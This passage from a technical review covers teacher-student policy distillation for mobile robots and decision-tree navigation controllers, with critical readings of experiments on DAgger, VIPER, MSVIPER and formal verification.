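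Averaging can also cause freezing. If the teacher drives forward when a door round the corner is open and reverses at the same speed when it is shut, the two speeds average to zero. A student that chose several actions at once could commit to one direction, but it would have no better basis for choosing which.

For policies that pick from a short list of actions, *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), a paper on choosing which measurements to take and not on robots, gives the highest agreement with the teacher that any student can reach:

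$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_{a}P(a^{\text{teacher}}=a\mid o)\right].$$

For each observation, the best student picks the teacher's most common action and is wrong whenever the teacher did something else. Suppose the student can infer the teacher's action in 588 of a run's 600 decisions, and the other 12 are like the one at the pallet, with two equally common actions. The highest agreement the student can expect is then $(588+6)/600$, or 99 per cent. A student with 99 per cent agreement may therefore have learned everything it can, with all six of its expected errors next to an obstacle.

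### Slowing down and looking around

A driver slows at a blind corner because someone may be behind it. A teacher that receives everyone's position does not need this caution. Suppose it takes the corner at 0.5 m/s when the way is clear and stops when someone is there, which happens in 2 per cent of runs. A student that cannot see round the corner and learns the average of these speeds will take it at 0.49 m/s. It might need to go much more slowly, but no demonstration shows a cautious approach to an empty corner.

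The same applies to any action whose only purpose is to gain information. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor whose cells run from $-N$ to $N$. The agent starts in the middle and can see only a few cells, and the goal is at one end. The sensible plan is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal is not there. The teacher knows where the goal is and always walks straight to it, so the student learns to step left or right with equal probability until it can see an end. If $N=10$ and the agent can see one cell to each side, this random walk takes 81 steps on average to bring an end into view, whereas walking in one direction takes 9. The whole trip then averages 91 steps instead of 19.

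A second example penalizes wrong guesses. One door has a reward of 1 but needs a code that the agent does not know. Of the other doors, which are unlocked, one has a reward of 2 and the rest have a penalty of 2. The teacher knows the best door and opens it at once. The student learns to open one of the unlocked doors at random, which gives an average of −0.67 when there are four doors. An agent that had learned the code would earn 1 every time, but the teacher never enters it, so the student does not learn it.

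Kim and colleagues tested this kind of search on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. In one task, an object was in one of four rooms, and only the teacher knew which. The student had its own observations and a record of the rooms it had visited. Over 100 episodes per method, a cloned student did about as well as a policy that picks one room at random and never tries another, and a DAgger student failed entirely.

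DAgger probably did worse than cloning because of the states in which it collects labels. In the recordings, the teacher heads towards a room only when that room is its destination, so a cloned student that sets off in one direction keeps going. With DAgger, the teacher also labels the student's runs towards the wrong rooms, and those labels direct it back to wherever the object is. To the student, the same situation then has contradictory labels. Kim and colleagues derive an inequality in which the aliasing error grows with every round. The inequality cannot hold indefinitely, because the error at any one observation has a maximum (0.25 at the pallet), but DAgger can still fill the training data with situations that have no consistent label.

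A teacher that is told where the obstacles are may also not learn to point the robot's camera at them. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) simulated a drone that had to hold a commanded velocity while avoiding four thick pillars. The teacher received the relative distance to each pillar, and the student had a camera with a limited field of view. The teachers succeeded in over 98 per cent of flights, but their students succeeded in only 5 per cent with cloning and 8 per cent with DAgger. The teachers had no reason to face the way they were flying, and their students often flew towards pillars they could not see. Messikommer and colleagues attribute the students' few successes to flights that happened to start with the camera facing the pillars.

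### What memory can restore

A student with memory can infer hidden facts from their effect on its earlier observations. If the robot turned less than commanded a second ago, the floor is probably slippery. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes Rapid Motor Adaptation, an established method in which a student infers the simulator's randomised physical properties from its recent observations. Memory can also retain information about an obstacle that has moved out of view.

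A record of past observations cannot recover information that has not affected any of them. The robot at the pallet has never seen the forklift, so a longer record of its own approach would not help. It would first have to move to where it can see behind the pallet, and the teacher does not demonstrate that move.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Enhancing Vision-Based Policies with Omni-View and Cross-Modality Knowledge Distillation for Mobile Robots*, measured how a narrow view affects a small mobile robot's success rate. Their expert received the relative positions of the obstacles, and networks with either one camera or four learned to imitate it. Each network had a memory of five steps. With depth images, a larger network reached the goal in 70 per cent of runs with one camera and 80 per cent with four, and a smaller network in 69 and 74 per cent. With colour images, the larger network succeeded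 in 38 and 49 per cent of runs and the smaller one in 31 and 40 per cent. Each figure comes from about 80 simulated and 20 real runs, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, but success was higher with four cameras in all four comparisons.

Even with depth images, the one-camera robot had minor collisions with obstacles that had left its field of view. Its five-step memory covers only half a second at ten decisions a second, and a robot can take longer than that to pass a box. A longer memory might prevent such collisions.

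Li and Zhao also trained a one-camera student to match the expert's actions and the internal features of a four-camera network, and it succeeded in 72 per cent of runs. The same kind of network without this extra training succeeded in 38 per cent, but its image-processing layers were fixed while the student's were adjusted to the robot's own data, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference. They argue that matching the features gives the student information about surroundings outside its view. But the matching can at most teach the student what is usually there, because in a particular run the student has only its camera images and its memory to show what is actually there.

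### When distillation can keep up with direct training

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied when a distilled student can match a policy trained by reinforcement learning from the same limited observations. Their theory uses a simplified sensor that usually reveals the true state but, with a small probability $q$, may return anything.

If the robot's motion is fully predictable, moving adds no uncertainty, and each new observation narrows down the possible states. An ideal student that used its whole history would then lose at most an amount proportional to $q$ compared with its teacher, no matter how long the run lasts.

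Unpredictable motion makes old observations go out of date. In the extreme case, where the state changes completely at random at every step, only the latest observation is useful, and it is sometimes wrong. Song and colleagues prove that in some tasks any student's runs, no matter how much it remembers, differ from the teacher's by at least an amount proportional to $\min(1,qT)$, where $q$ is the probability that an observation is wrong and $T$ is the number of steps. With a sensor that is wrong once in 100 readings and a run of 600 steps, $qT$ is 6, so the bound is at its maximum.

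Reinforcement learning can look for the action that works best on average when the state is uncertain, without having to reproduce the teacher's runs. Song and colleagues show that with a reliable enough sensor, the gap between the learned policy and the best policy for the same observations can shrink exponentially as memory gets longer, even if motion is random. However, the computation needed grows exponentially with memory length.

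They then trained simulated walking figures, giving every policy a short stack of recent observations. With no noise in the motors, DAgger did best in all three tasks and trained faster than reinforcement learning. Cloning was competitive only in the easiest task. When they added random errors to the motor commands, reinforcement learning did better than DAgger, and its lead generally grew with the noise. A longer stack sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help the distilled student.

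Foster and colleagues found that a cloned student's errors grew little with the length of the run when the student could represent its teacher exactly. Song and colleagues studied similar tasks with students that lacked some of the teacher's information. As runs went from 50 to 450 steps, a cloned student's shortfall grew strongly, and a DAgger student's grew more weakly. They suggest that the student's inability to represent the teacher is a more fundamental cause of this growth than a shortage of examples.

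Song and colleagues did not test navigation, but if their result applies there, distillation should work best for a wheeled robot that moves predictably among fixed shelves, where every scan adds information about its surroundings. People who walk in from outside its view add randomness that memory does not remove.

### A matched comparison on a robot arm

The earlier comparison of distilled and directly trained policies by Marangola and colleagues concerns a robot arm, not a robot that navigates. The policies had matched networks, and each method had a computing budget equivalent to 150 hours of training on one data-centre graphics card.

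The arm had to insert a square peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance, push a T-shaped block into place, and pick up a cube.

| Task | Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | Trained directly | 82.3% | 66.7% | 30 |
| Peg | Distilled | 78.5% | 23.3% | 30 |
| T-shaped block | Trained directly | 99.3% | 76.7% | 30 |
| T-shaped block | Distilled | 93.6% | 30.0% | 30 |
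| Cube | Trained directly | 99.7% | 100% | 20 |
| Cube | Distilled | 96.4% | 100% | 20 |

When training also updated the distilled student's image-processing network, the student did even worse on the real arm, with success rates of 6.7 per cent on the peg and 16.7 per cent on the block.

Even on the easy task, the directly trained policy did better than the distilled one once the objects changed. In 20 attempts at each of four objects that neither policy had seen in training, it succeeded 88.8 per cent of the time and the distilled policy 50.0 per cent. This fits the earlier simulated tests, in which the distilled policies' performance fell far more under changes such as objects four times heavier, a camera image shifted by 24 pixels and pushes of 80 newtons.

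Marangola and colleagues trained each method three times from different random starting points, gave each resulting policy five trial attempts on the real arm, and reported hardware figures for the most successful one. This probably makes both methods look better than a typical training run would. They also developed the directly trained method, DRIFT, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitor. But matching the networks and computing budgets rules out some obvious unfairness, and the differences on the two harder tasks are large (20 successes against 7, and 23 against 9).

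The realizability gap is probably not the main reason the distilled policies failed on the real arm. A student that averages contradictory actions should also do so in simulation, where the two methods differed by only 3.8 points on the peg and 5.7 on the block. Most of the difference appeared on hardware. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these students performed badly in new conditions than that they lacked necessary information. A navigation student that cannot see round corners could have a much larger gap in simulation, as the drone students did.

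### Changing the teacher

One remedy is to train a teacher that the student can copy. Messikommer and colleagues train the two together and subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward wherever they disagree:

$$r(s,a)-D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid s),\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid s)\right).$$

The second term measures the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities for each action. In this setup, where commands are continuous, it amounts to the squared difference between their commands, weighted more heavily when the teacher's choice is more precise. The teacher therefore learns to avoid situations in which the student would lack the information to choose the right action.

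Calculating the penalty directly would require rendering the student's camera image at every step. To avoid this, a third network learns to predict the student's action from the teacher's inputs, and the simulator renders images at only some steps.

In a test maze, the teacher could distinguish the path from deadly lava, but the two looked identical to the student. A teacher without the penalty took the short way through the maze, and its students failed to follow it. With the penalty, the teacher went around the outside, and its student reached the goal in every test run. In the drone task, the penalty led the teacher to turn its camera in the direction of flight, although the reward had no term for this.

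The penalty raised the drone student's success rate from 38 to 46 per cent. DAgger achieved 8 per cent, so most of the improvement over it came from the system's other features, such as a final network layer that teacher and student share. These are averages of three training runs, and the results without the penalty varied by about 11 points between runs, so the penalty's effect on this task is uncertain. In a second task, opening a drawer with a robot arm, the penalty raised the success rate from 61 to 88 per cent.

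The method requires extra networks and joint training, and it makes the teacher perform somewhat worse. A route that avoids everything the student cannot see may be long, and some buildings have no such route. The aligned drone student still failed in more than half of its flights, all of which were simulated.

Song and colleagues tried the simpler change of training the teacher with more motor noise than the student would face. The students had to walk with a noise level of 0.2. Compared with a teacher trained at that level, teachers trained with more noise produced substantially better students for a humanoid figure and slightly better ones for a dog. The benefit disappeared when the student's task had no noise. Their explanation is that a teacher used to unreliable motors acts more similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses two of them. In a warehouse, such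 a teacher might keep further from the shelves, so a student's error of a few centimetres would do less harm.

Developers can also give the teacher less information. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor task, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned best from teachers whose view was closest to their own. Finke and colleagues' laser-guided teacher also fits this approach, since it did not receive exact obstacle positions.

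A student that receives less information than its teacher can avoid one of the teacher's faults. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025), robots carry an object together, and the teacher receives the current stage of the task from the simulator. If the object falls far from the target late in the task, the teacher cannot return to the first stage. The student has to infer the stage from its observations, so it can detect that the object needs picking up again and start over.

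### Giving the student its own reward

Another approach is to follow imitation with reinforcement learning. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), a humanoid robot learns to open doors in three phases. A privileged teacher learns first, then a camera-based student copies it with DAgger, and finally the student continues with reinforcement learning, with success or failure as the only signal. The last phase is meant to reduce the effects of the student's limited view.

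*Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) combines imitation and reinforcement learning in one loss for a humanoid that handles objects:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAgger}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises during training and stays at 0.9 for the last 20,000 of 28,000 updates. The student mostly imitates the teacher at first, which gives it a reasonable way of moving, and its own results matter more later in training.

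Reinforcement learning should work well at the pallet. A student that drives straight ahead hits the pallet and loses 50 points, but small random variations in its steering sometimes take it past on one side or the other. Reinforcement learning makes the variations that avoid the pallet more likely. The student then no longer hits the pallet, though it may still choose the blocked side.

The locked door is a harder case. After imitation, the student opens the other doors at random, and reward can't reinforce typing the right code until the student types it by accident. For a code of five decimal digits, the chance is 1 in 100,000 per attempt. Weihs and colleagues point out that this student is worse off than one that never imitated, because it also has to unlearn opening the wrong doors.

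Weihs and colleagues' own method, ADVISOR, sets how much the student imitates the teacher in each state. An auxiliary network predicts the teacher's action from the student's observations. The student imitates where the prediction is accurate and learns mainly from reward elsewhere. They report that ADVISOR outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning and simpler combinations of the two on a set of tasks that included navigation in realistic simulated homes. Kim and colleagues warn that combining imitation with reward can make training unstable, because the reward may favour an action that conflicts with the teacher's label. In the drone experiment, two methods that combined them reached 30 and 31 per cent, well above DAgger but below the 46 per cent with the adapted teacher.

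Kim and colleagues propose two other ways to use a teacher that has information the student lacks. The first, CritiQ, queries the teacher only in states that the teacher's runs did not reach. This gives the student some examples of recovery without adding contradictory labels everywhere. The second, ReTRy, trains the student by reinforcement learning but starts its episodes at points along the teacher's runs, including runs the teacher begins from places the student has reached. Some of these points are close to the goal, so the student finds the reward sooner.

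In simulation, ReTRy succeeded nearly every time on all three search tasks. On a real robot that had to find an object in one of three drawers, it succeeded in all 12 attempts. CritiQ succeeded 78 per cent of the time in the simulated drawer task and in about 8 of 12 real attempts. CritiQ learned faster than ReTRy, but it depends on a second network to recognise unfamiliar states, and mistakes in that network add misleading examples. ReTRy can struggle when there are many places to explore, and it needs a simulator that can start an episode from any chosen state.

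### Training directly on the robot's own sensors

Developers can also omit the teacher and train the final policy by reinforcement learning on the observations it will have on the robot. The policy then has no teacher's actions to average, and an action that gains information can earn reward by improving what the robot does next. The main difficulty is the computation needed to simulate sensor data and to learn to see and act together, which distillation was meant to avoid.

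Marangola and colleagues reduce the computation this takes by using an image-processing network already trained on many ordinary pictures. This network stays fixed, so only the smaller control network has to learn, and fast, less realistic rendering is good enough. Only the critic receives privileged information. For navigation, they cite PoliFormer (2024), which combined a fixed image network with reinforcement learning and moved from simulation to real robots without further training.

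Directly trained policies can also fail on real robots. When Marangola and colleagues replaced the fixed image network with two others, the directly trained policies still inserted the peg in about 73 per cent of simulated attempts, but in only 3.3 and 10.0 per cent of real ones. The distilled student with the better image network succeeded in 23.3 per cent of real attempts. The choice of image network can therefore matter as much as the choice between distillation and direct training.

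Exploration can also fail. In the four-room search of Kim and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded, and in the drawer search the policy settled into not exploring. Yu and colleagues used distillation to try to avoid this kind of mediocre solution. Rewards in both searches were sparse. The warehouse robot also earns points for progress towards its goal, which makes learning easier, but it earns nothing for checking a blind corner.

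Whether a directly trained robot slows at the corner therefore depends on the size of the penalties. Suppose it is 100 steps from the goal, someone stands behind the corner in 2 per cent of runs, and halving its speed over the last metre would always prevent a collision. With the discount factor of 0.99, the 50 points for finishing are worth 18.3, but slowing down delays the finish by 20 steps and reduces them to 15.0. If the robot does not slow down, its expected reward is $0.98\times18.3-0.02\times50\approx16.9$ points, ignoring the smaller terms. Driving fast therefore gives a higher average reward, and a policy that maximised this reward would hit anyone standing behind the corner. The collision penalty would have to be about 150 points, three times its actual value, for slowing down to be better.

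## Decision trees as navigation controllers

A decision tree makes it easier to check whether a robot will slow down at a blind corner, which an engineer cannot tell from a neural network's weights. Each of the tree's yes-or-no tests compares one number in the observation with a threshold, such as whether the nearest obstacle ahead is less than 0.4 m away. The answers lead to a *leaf*, which holds an action. To see why the robot turned left, an engineer can follow the answers from the top of the tree to the leaf.

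A programmer can also correct a fault in a tree by changing a leaf, without retraining. Software can check a tree much faster than a network. Bastani and colleagues measured how much a Pong-playing tree's observation could change before its action changed. This took under 3 seconds per state. For a network, an established tool took between 12 seconds and almost 11 minutes on four of the same five states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

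Trees are hard to train by trial and error because their actions change abruptly at the thresholds, and small adjustments give little indication of what would improve them. Bastani and colleagues used an existing reinforcement learning method to train a tree on cart-pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. After 200,000 attempts, the tree scored 104 out of 200. A tree copied from a trained network scored 200 with only three nodes (one test and two leaves).

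### How VIPER chooses what the tree should learn

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER, a version of DAgger, to copy policies into decision trees. VIPER collects labelled states in the same way as DAgger, but before training each tree, it gives more weight to states where a mistake would do more harm.

1. Each recorded state $s$ receives the weight

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected total reward if the teacher drives from $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the robot first takes action $a$ and the teacher then takes over. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost if the robot takes the worst possible action in $s$ before the teacher takes over.

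2. VIPER draws a training set from the recorded states, with probabilities proportional to their weights. A standard algorithm called CART then builds a tree by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates the teacher's actions.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in test runs.

Suppose the warehouse robot is 100 steps from its goal, where the 50 points for finishing are worth 18.3. In an open hall, the worst command delays it by about two steps, so the weight is about 0.36. If it is 4 cm from a shelf, the worst command causes a collision, which forfeits the 18.3 points and loses another 50, so the weight is 68.3. The state beside the shelf is about 190 times as likely to enter the training set.

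This lets the tree be much smaller. For a perfect score at Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, and DAgger without the weights needed 7,967.

VIPER's weight depends on the worst available action, whichever action the tree chooses. With a shelf on the robot's right, turning left a little too sharply is harmless and turning right causes a crash, but VIPER treats the two mistakes alike. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) instead penalizes each action by $V(s)-Q(s,a)$, so a tree that cannot copy the teacher in some state learns the least harmful alternative. The method trains only on recordings of the teacher, and with small trees it also needs an extra penalty for every disagreement with the teacher.

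Many navigation teachers learn with PPO, which does not produce $Q$. For these teachers, VIPER instead uses the log of the teacher's probability for each action. This measures how unlikely the teacher is to choose an action, which may differ from how much the action would reduce future reward. Bastani and colleagues proved a performance bound for the weighted form of DAgger, but the bound does not cover VIPER because the proof requires a kind of learning algorithm that does not exist for trees.

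A very small tree may do badly because it is trained to imitate a teacher rather than to maximize reward. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared VIPER, an imitation method, with a solver that searches for the tree with the highest reward. In one task, an agent crosses a 12-by-12 grid of ice and holes, and its moves are partly random. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1, VIPER's tree of at most eight leaves scored 0.19 and the solver's tree scored 0.68. The teacher often crossed the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used leaves on that side. VIPER's tree never reached the right-hand side, and it had too few leaves for the left to avoid the holes there.

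The solver needs a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. A robot with a laser scanner has far too many possible observations for such a list. The largest task the solver was tested on, tic-tac-toe, had only 2,424 states, and VIPER did better on it within the two-hour limit (0.80 against 0.43).

### Replacing a curve with steps

Each test in an ordinary decision tree uses one input, but safe driving often depends on a combination of inputs. For example, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² from a speed of $v$ needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, which is 0.5 m at 1 m/s and 0.125 m at 0.5 m/s. A neural network can approximate this curve closely, while a tree has to divide the speeds into ranges and use one braking distance for each.

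A decision tree might divide speeds from 0 to 1 m/s into four equal ranges and use, for each range, the braking distance that is correct for its middle speed.

| Speed range (m/s) | Tree brakes at | Needed at the top of the range | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 0.008 m | 0.031 m | 2 cm |
| 0.25–0.5 | 0.070 m | 0.125 m | 5 cm |
| 0.5–0.75 | 0.195 m | 0.281 m | 9 cm |
| 0.75–1 | 0.383 m | 0.500 m | 12 cm |

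At 1 m/s, one leaf of the decision tree makes the robot start braking 12 cm too late, so it hits the obstacle at 0.48 m/s. At 0.75 m/s, the same leaf makes it brake 10 cm too early, which is harmless. The late braking amounts to only one or two wrong decisions, so it would barely lower the tree's agreement with the teacher.

More ranges reduce the error slowly. With $N$ equal ranges, the shortfall at top speed is

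$$\frac{1}{2N}-\frac{1}{8N^2}$$

metres, so the tree needs 50 ranges to get below 1 cm. If braking also depends on five grades of floor grip, it needs 250. The designer could instead set each braking distance for the top of its range. The robot would then never brake too late, but at 0.75 m/s it would brake 22 cm too early, and it might stop in front of gaps it could pass through.

A better remedy is to compute the combination beforehand. If the observation includes the distance to the obstacle minus $v^2/2$, a single test gives the exact rule. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) similarly gives a tree for a simulated pendulum an extra input, the sum of the pole's angle and a multiple of its speed of rotation. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and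 Iqbal (2026) distilled policies for simulated drones. Their trees agreed with the networks on 78.2 per cent of decisions when they used raw observations, and on 97.9 per cent when they used hand-designed inputs such as the distance to the nearest target. However, the designer has to know which combinations matter, and a braking input based on the wrong deceleration would be wrong at every speed.

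Without such inputs, complicated movement needs very large trees. Bastani and colleagues used a tree of 9,757 nodes to come within about 4 per cent of their teacher's reward on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees limited to 1,024 leaves performed about as well as their teachers in most tasks but much worse on HalfCheetah and on a walking figure, probably because of the limit. In a moon-landing task, the tree did much better than its teacher, possibly because the simpler policy generalised better.

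### Chattering

A tree can also output only a limited number of commands, since each leaf normally holds one fixed command. Suppose the warehouse robot's tree can turn left or right at 0.5 rad/s or drive straight. At ten decisions a second, each turn changes the heading by 0.05 radian. If the tree turns whenever the heading is off by more than 0.01 radian, a robot pointing 0.02 radian too far left turns right and ends up 0.03 radian too far right. It then turns left, returns to its earlier heading and repeats the cycle. Control engineers call the rapid switching *chattering* and the repeating movement a *limit cycle*. A teacher with continuous commands would correct the original error by turning right at 0.2 rad/s for one step, then drive straight.

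In this example, the designer can stop the oscillation by letting the robot drive straight whenever the error is at most 0.025 radian, half the size of one turn. Any turn then ends inside the permitted band. The heading becomes slightly less exact. (Late commands can also make a robot oscillate, even if its turning rate is continuous.)

Al-Tamari and Kadour observed chattering in their pendulum. The teacher kept the pole almost still with small, smooth forces. The tree, which was at most seven tests deep, kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 trials, but it switched the direction of the force rapidly while the pole swung between two positions. The success rate alone would not have revealed this. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could cause severe wear on a real machine, and they suggest smoothing the tree's output. On a mobile robot, smoothing would also delay an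 emergency stop unless the stop command bypassed it.

The paper reports that the pole swings about ±0.5 radian, but an attempt counts as a failure beyond ±0.209 radian, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. It also describes the result as mathematical proof that the pole's movement stays within bounds, although the result rests on simulated runs. However, its plot of the forces clearly shows the chattering, which control theory would predict.

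### Trees on wheeled robots

In 2021, Roth, Liang and Manocha presented XAI-N, a method for sensor-based robot navigation with expert policies and decision trees. They and two colleagues followed it with *MSVIPER* (2022), a version of VIPER for robots. *MSVIPER* ("MS" stands for "multiple scenario") first trained a network with PPO in increasingly difficult simulated environments. It then copied the network into a tree using runs from several of those environments, to include more of the critical states in which a wrong action causes a collision.

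The indoor tree takes 213 numbers as input. Each laser scan becomes a grid of 70 cells around the robot, and the tree receives the grids from the current and two previous time steps, which gives 210 numbers. The other three are the distance to the goal, the direction of the goal, and the robot's last action.

In VIPER, each new tree chooses the actions and the teacher labels the states the tree reaches, but in MSVIPER's published algorithm the teacher chooses the actions in every round. The published algorithm also draws training examples at random, without VIPER's weights, so it amounts to behaviour cloning on several scenarios. Roth and colleagues nevertheless base their performance bound on VIPER's, which assumes that the data includes states reached by the student. If their software followed the published algorithm, the bound does not apply to their trees. They acknowledge that the tree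 may face a different distribution of states from the one in its training data.

They compared the teacher, ordinary VIPER on a single scenario, and MSVIPER, all in simulation.

| Task | Policy | Average reward per step | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Teacher network | 0.29 | – |
| Obstacle avoidance | Single-scenario VIPER | 0.23 | 2,651 |
| Obstacle avoidance | MSVIPER | 0.30 | 411 |
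| Find and follow a person | Teacher network | 0.464 | – |
| Find and follow a person | Single-scenario VIPER | 0.097 | 2,073 |
| Find and follow a person | MSVIPER | 0.19 | 1,681 |

MSVIPER's tree performed about as well as the teacher in obstacle avoidance. Its lead of 0.01 could easily be due to chance, especially since Roth and colleagues kept the best of several trees. They do not report collision rates, so the two policies could still differ in safety.

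In the other task, which Roth and colleagues ran only in simulation, the robot had to leave a room, find a person in a white shirt among scattered boxes and follow that person. The tree earned only 41 per cent of the teacher's reward. Roth and colleagues note that some tasks may need an impractically large tree, but the comparison does not show whether this tree did poorly because of its size or because it lacked suitable examples.

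Even the successful tree is only partly readable. A person can follow any one of its decisions through at most 16 tests, but would struggle to keep all 411 nodes in mind.

### Editing out freezing and oscillation

Roth and colleagues then looked for faults they could correct without retraining. To find leaves that might make the robot freeze, their program lists every leaf whose action is to stop and whose range of observations includes stationary obstacles. It replaces the stop command with a turn on the spot, away from the side with more obstacles.

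To address oscillation, the program runs the tree in simulation and records which leaves are active while the robot alternates between left and right. It then gives those leaves slower commands. If a leaf is also active during normal driving, the program can split it in two and change only the part associated with oscillation.

| Fault | Nodes in the tree | Nodes edited | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
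| Freezing | 319 | 12 | 100% | 5% |
| Oscillation | 1,429 | 11 | 96% | 6% |

The freezing figures are percentages of trials. Roth and colleagues define the oscillation percentage as a share of time steps in one place and as a share of trials in another.

Roth and colleagues cite these large reductions when they describe the results of driving two small wheeled robots, a Jackal and a Turtlebot, around a laboratory with furniture and moving people. They do not state how many trials the percentages are based on, or whether those trials took place on the robots or in simulation. If 5 per cent means one freeze in 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 25 per cent. If it means five in 100, the range would be about 2 to 11 per cent.

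The freezing figures also probably describe the single-scenario VIPER tree, not an MSVIPER tree. Roth and colleagues write that their table includes the VIPER tree that improved most, which was trained on 5,000 examples, and only the freezing row lists that number. They report that an MSVIPER tree trained on 1,000 examples did not freeze. The oscillation row describes an MSVIPER tree, which needed 11 edits, compared with 31 for the corresponding single-scenario tree.

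Roth and colleagues give no freezing or oscillation rates for the teacher, so neither row shows whether the fault came from it. Some trees froze and others did not, so if they all copied the same teacher, the copying must have contributed. A tree that cannot distinguish a waiting pedestrian from a crate may put both in a leaf that stops the robot. Once nothing is moving, the observation hardly changes and keeps leading to the same leaf. A network that picks its actions with some randomness might eventually pick one that moves the robot.

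The explanation for oscillation is less consistent. Roth and colleagues describe the edits as correcting an imperfect teacher, but they also say that MSVIPER's tree needed fewer edits because it copied the teacher more closely. If the teacher oscillated, a closer copy should oscillate too. Running the teacher in the same trials and counting its faults would show whether the oscillation came from the teacher.

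An edit can also introduce new faults. The same leaf may cover both stationary and moving obstacles, so after an edit, a robot that used to wait for a pedestrian may turn instead. Turning on the spot is safe for a round robot, but a long one can hit a shelf with its corner. Roth and colleagues report only the fault that each edit was meant to reduce, so an engineer using this method would have to test for collisions again after editing.

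They tested the teacher and the trees outdoors on a larger robot, a Husky, and the two performed very similarly on uneven ground. Editing two nodes of a 17-node tree reduced oscillation from 0.092 to 0.076 (17 per cent). Changing one node reduced vibration from 0.53 to 0.48 (about 9 per cent). These improvements are much smaller than those indoors, but this tree oscillated little to begin with.

More recent research has focused on proving that trees are safe. Of the work discussed here, the 2026 studies ran their trees only in simulation, so Roth and colleagues' trials remain the main evidence from real robots.

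### What a proof about a tree covers

Test runs cover a limited number of starting states, whereas formal verification can cover all of them within a given range. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) use reachability analysis, which starts with a box containing every permitted starting state, for example all speeds from 0.9 to 1 m/s and all distances from 1 to 1.1 m.

1. The tree's thresholds cut the box into pieces, each of which belongs to one leaf and therefore has a single action.
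2. A mathematical model of the motion gives the states that each piece can reach in one step. The program encloses them in a new box, which may be slightly too large.
3. If a box overlaps the unsafe region, the program reports a possible violation. Otherwise it repeats the procedure for the next step.

If no box reaches the unsafe region within $n$ steps, the tree is safe for $n$ steps from every permitted start. The boxes can be too large, so a reported violation may be a false alarm. The braking tree from the earlier example would fail this check, and the violation would be real, since some of its boxes would reach the obstacle while the robot was still moving.

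A tree with good test results can still fail the check. König and colleagues trained trees by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and checked them on cart-pole. None of the trees with a nearly perfect average score passed for the full 200 steps, and one passed for only 27.

Bastani and colleagues found a fault in a distilled tree that had scored perfectly on a simplified version of Pong. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, so distillation had introduced it, though the network may have had other faults that nobody found. Adding one node corrected the tree, and a second check proved that it would never lose.

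A verifier can also guide retraining. König and colleagues started half of their new training episodes in the regions that led to violations. On cart-pole, this increased the average number of steps they could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. In a task where a car has to build up speed to leave a valley, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reached the goal from every permitted start. Unlike editing by hand, this does not require a programmer to work out the correction.

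Cart-pole has only four state variables. A tree with the 213 inputs that Roth and colleagues used would be much harder to verify, because each threshold can split the boxes into more pieces. The verifier would also need a model of how every laser reading changes as the robot and the people around it move.

If engineers verify a tree but deploy the network it came from, the proof does not cover the deployed controller. Farooq and Iqbal took this approach with teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for targets on a 20-by-20 grid. For five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. The estimated probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3 per cent, below the 1 per cent limit.

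To transfer this result to the networks, they derive the bound

$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the share of decisions on which tree and network disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1 per cent disagreement, the limit on the network's collision probability is 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. To keep it below 1 per cent, tree and network would have to agree on about 99.997 per cent of decisions.

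Farooq and Iqbal therefore tested the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions in 0.2 per cent. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements between the tree and the network occurred near another drone, which may explain why their collision rates were so similar. But they could have measured the network's collision rate without a tree.

Their figure for the trees is also an estimate, not a strict limit, as they acknowledge. When the program checks a pair of drones, it represents the others by statistics from 1,000 earlier runs. For seven drones, they calculate that errors in these statistics could raise the collision probability by as much as 1.68 percentage points. They claim that the total would still be below 1 per cent, which is a mistake because the added error alone is larger than that.

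Deploying the verified tree itself avoids the transfer problem, but the proof still depends on correct sensor readings. If forklift tines are below the plane of the laser scanner, the robot may drive into them even when the tree responds exactly as the proof requires.

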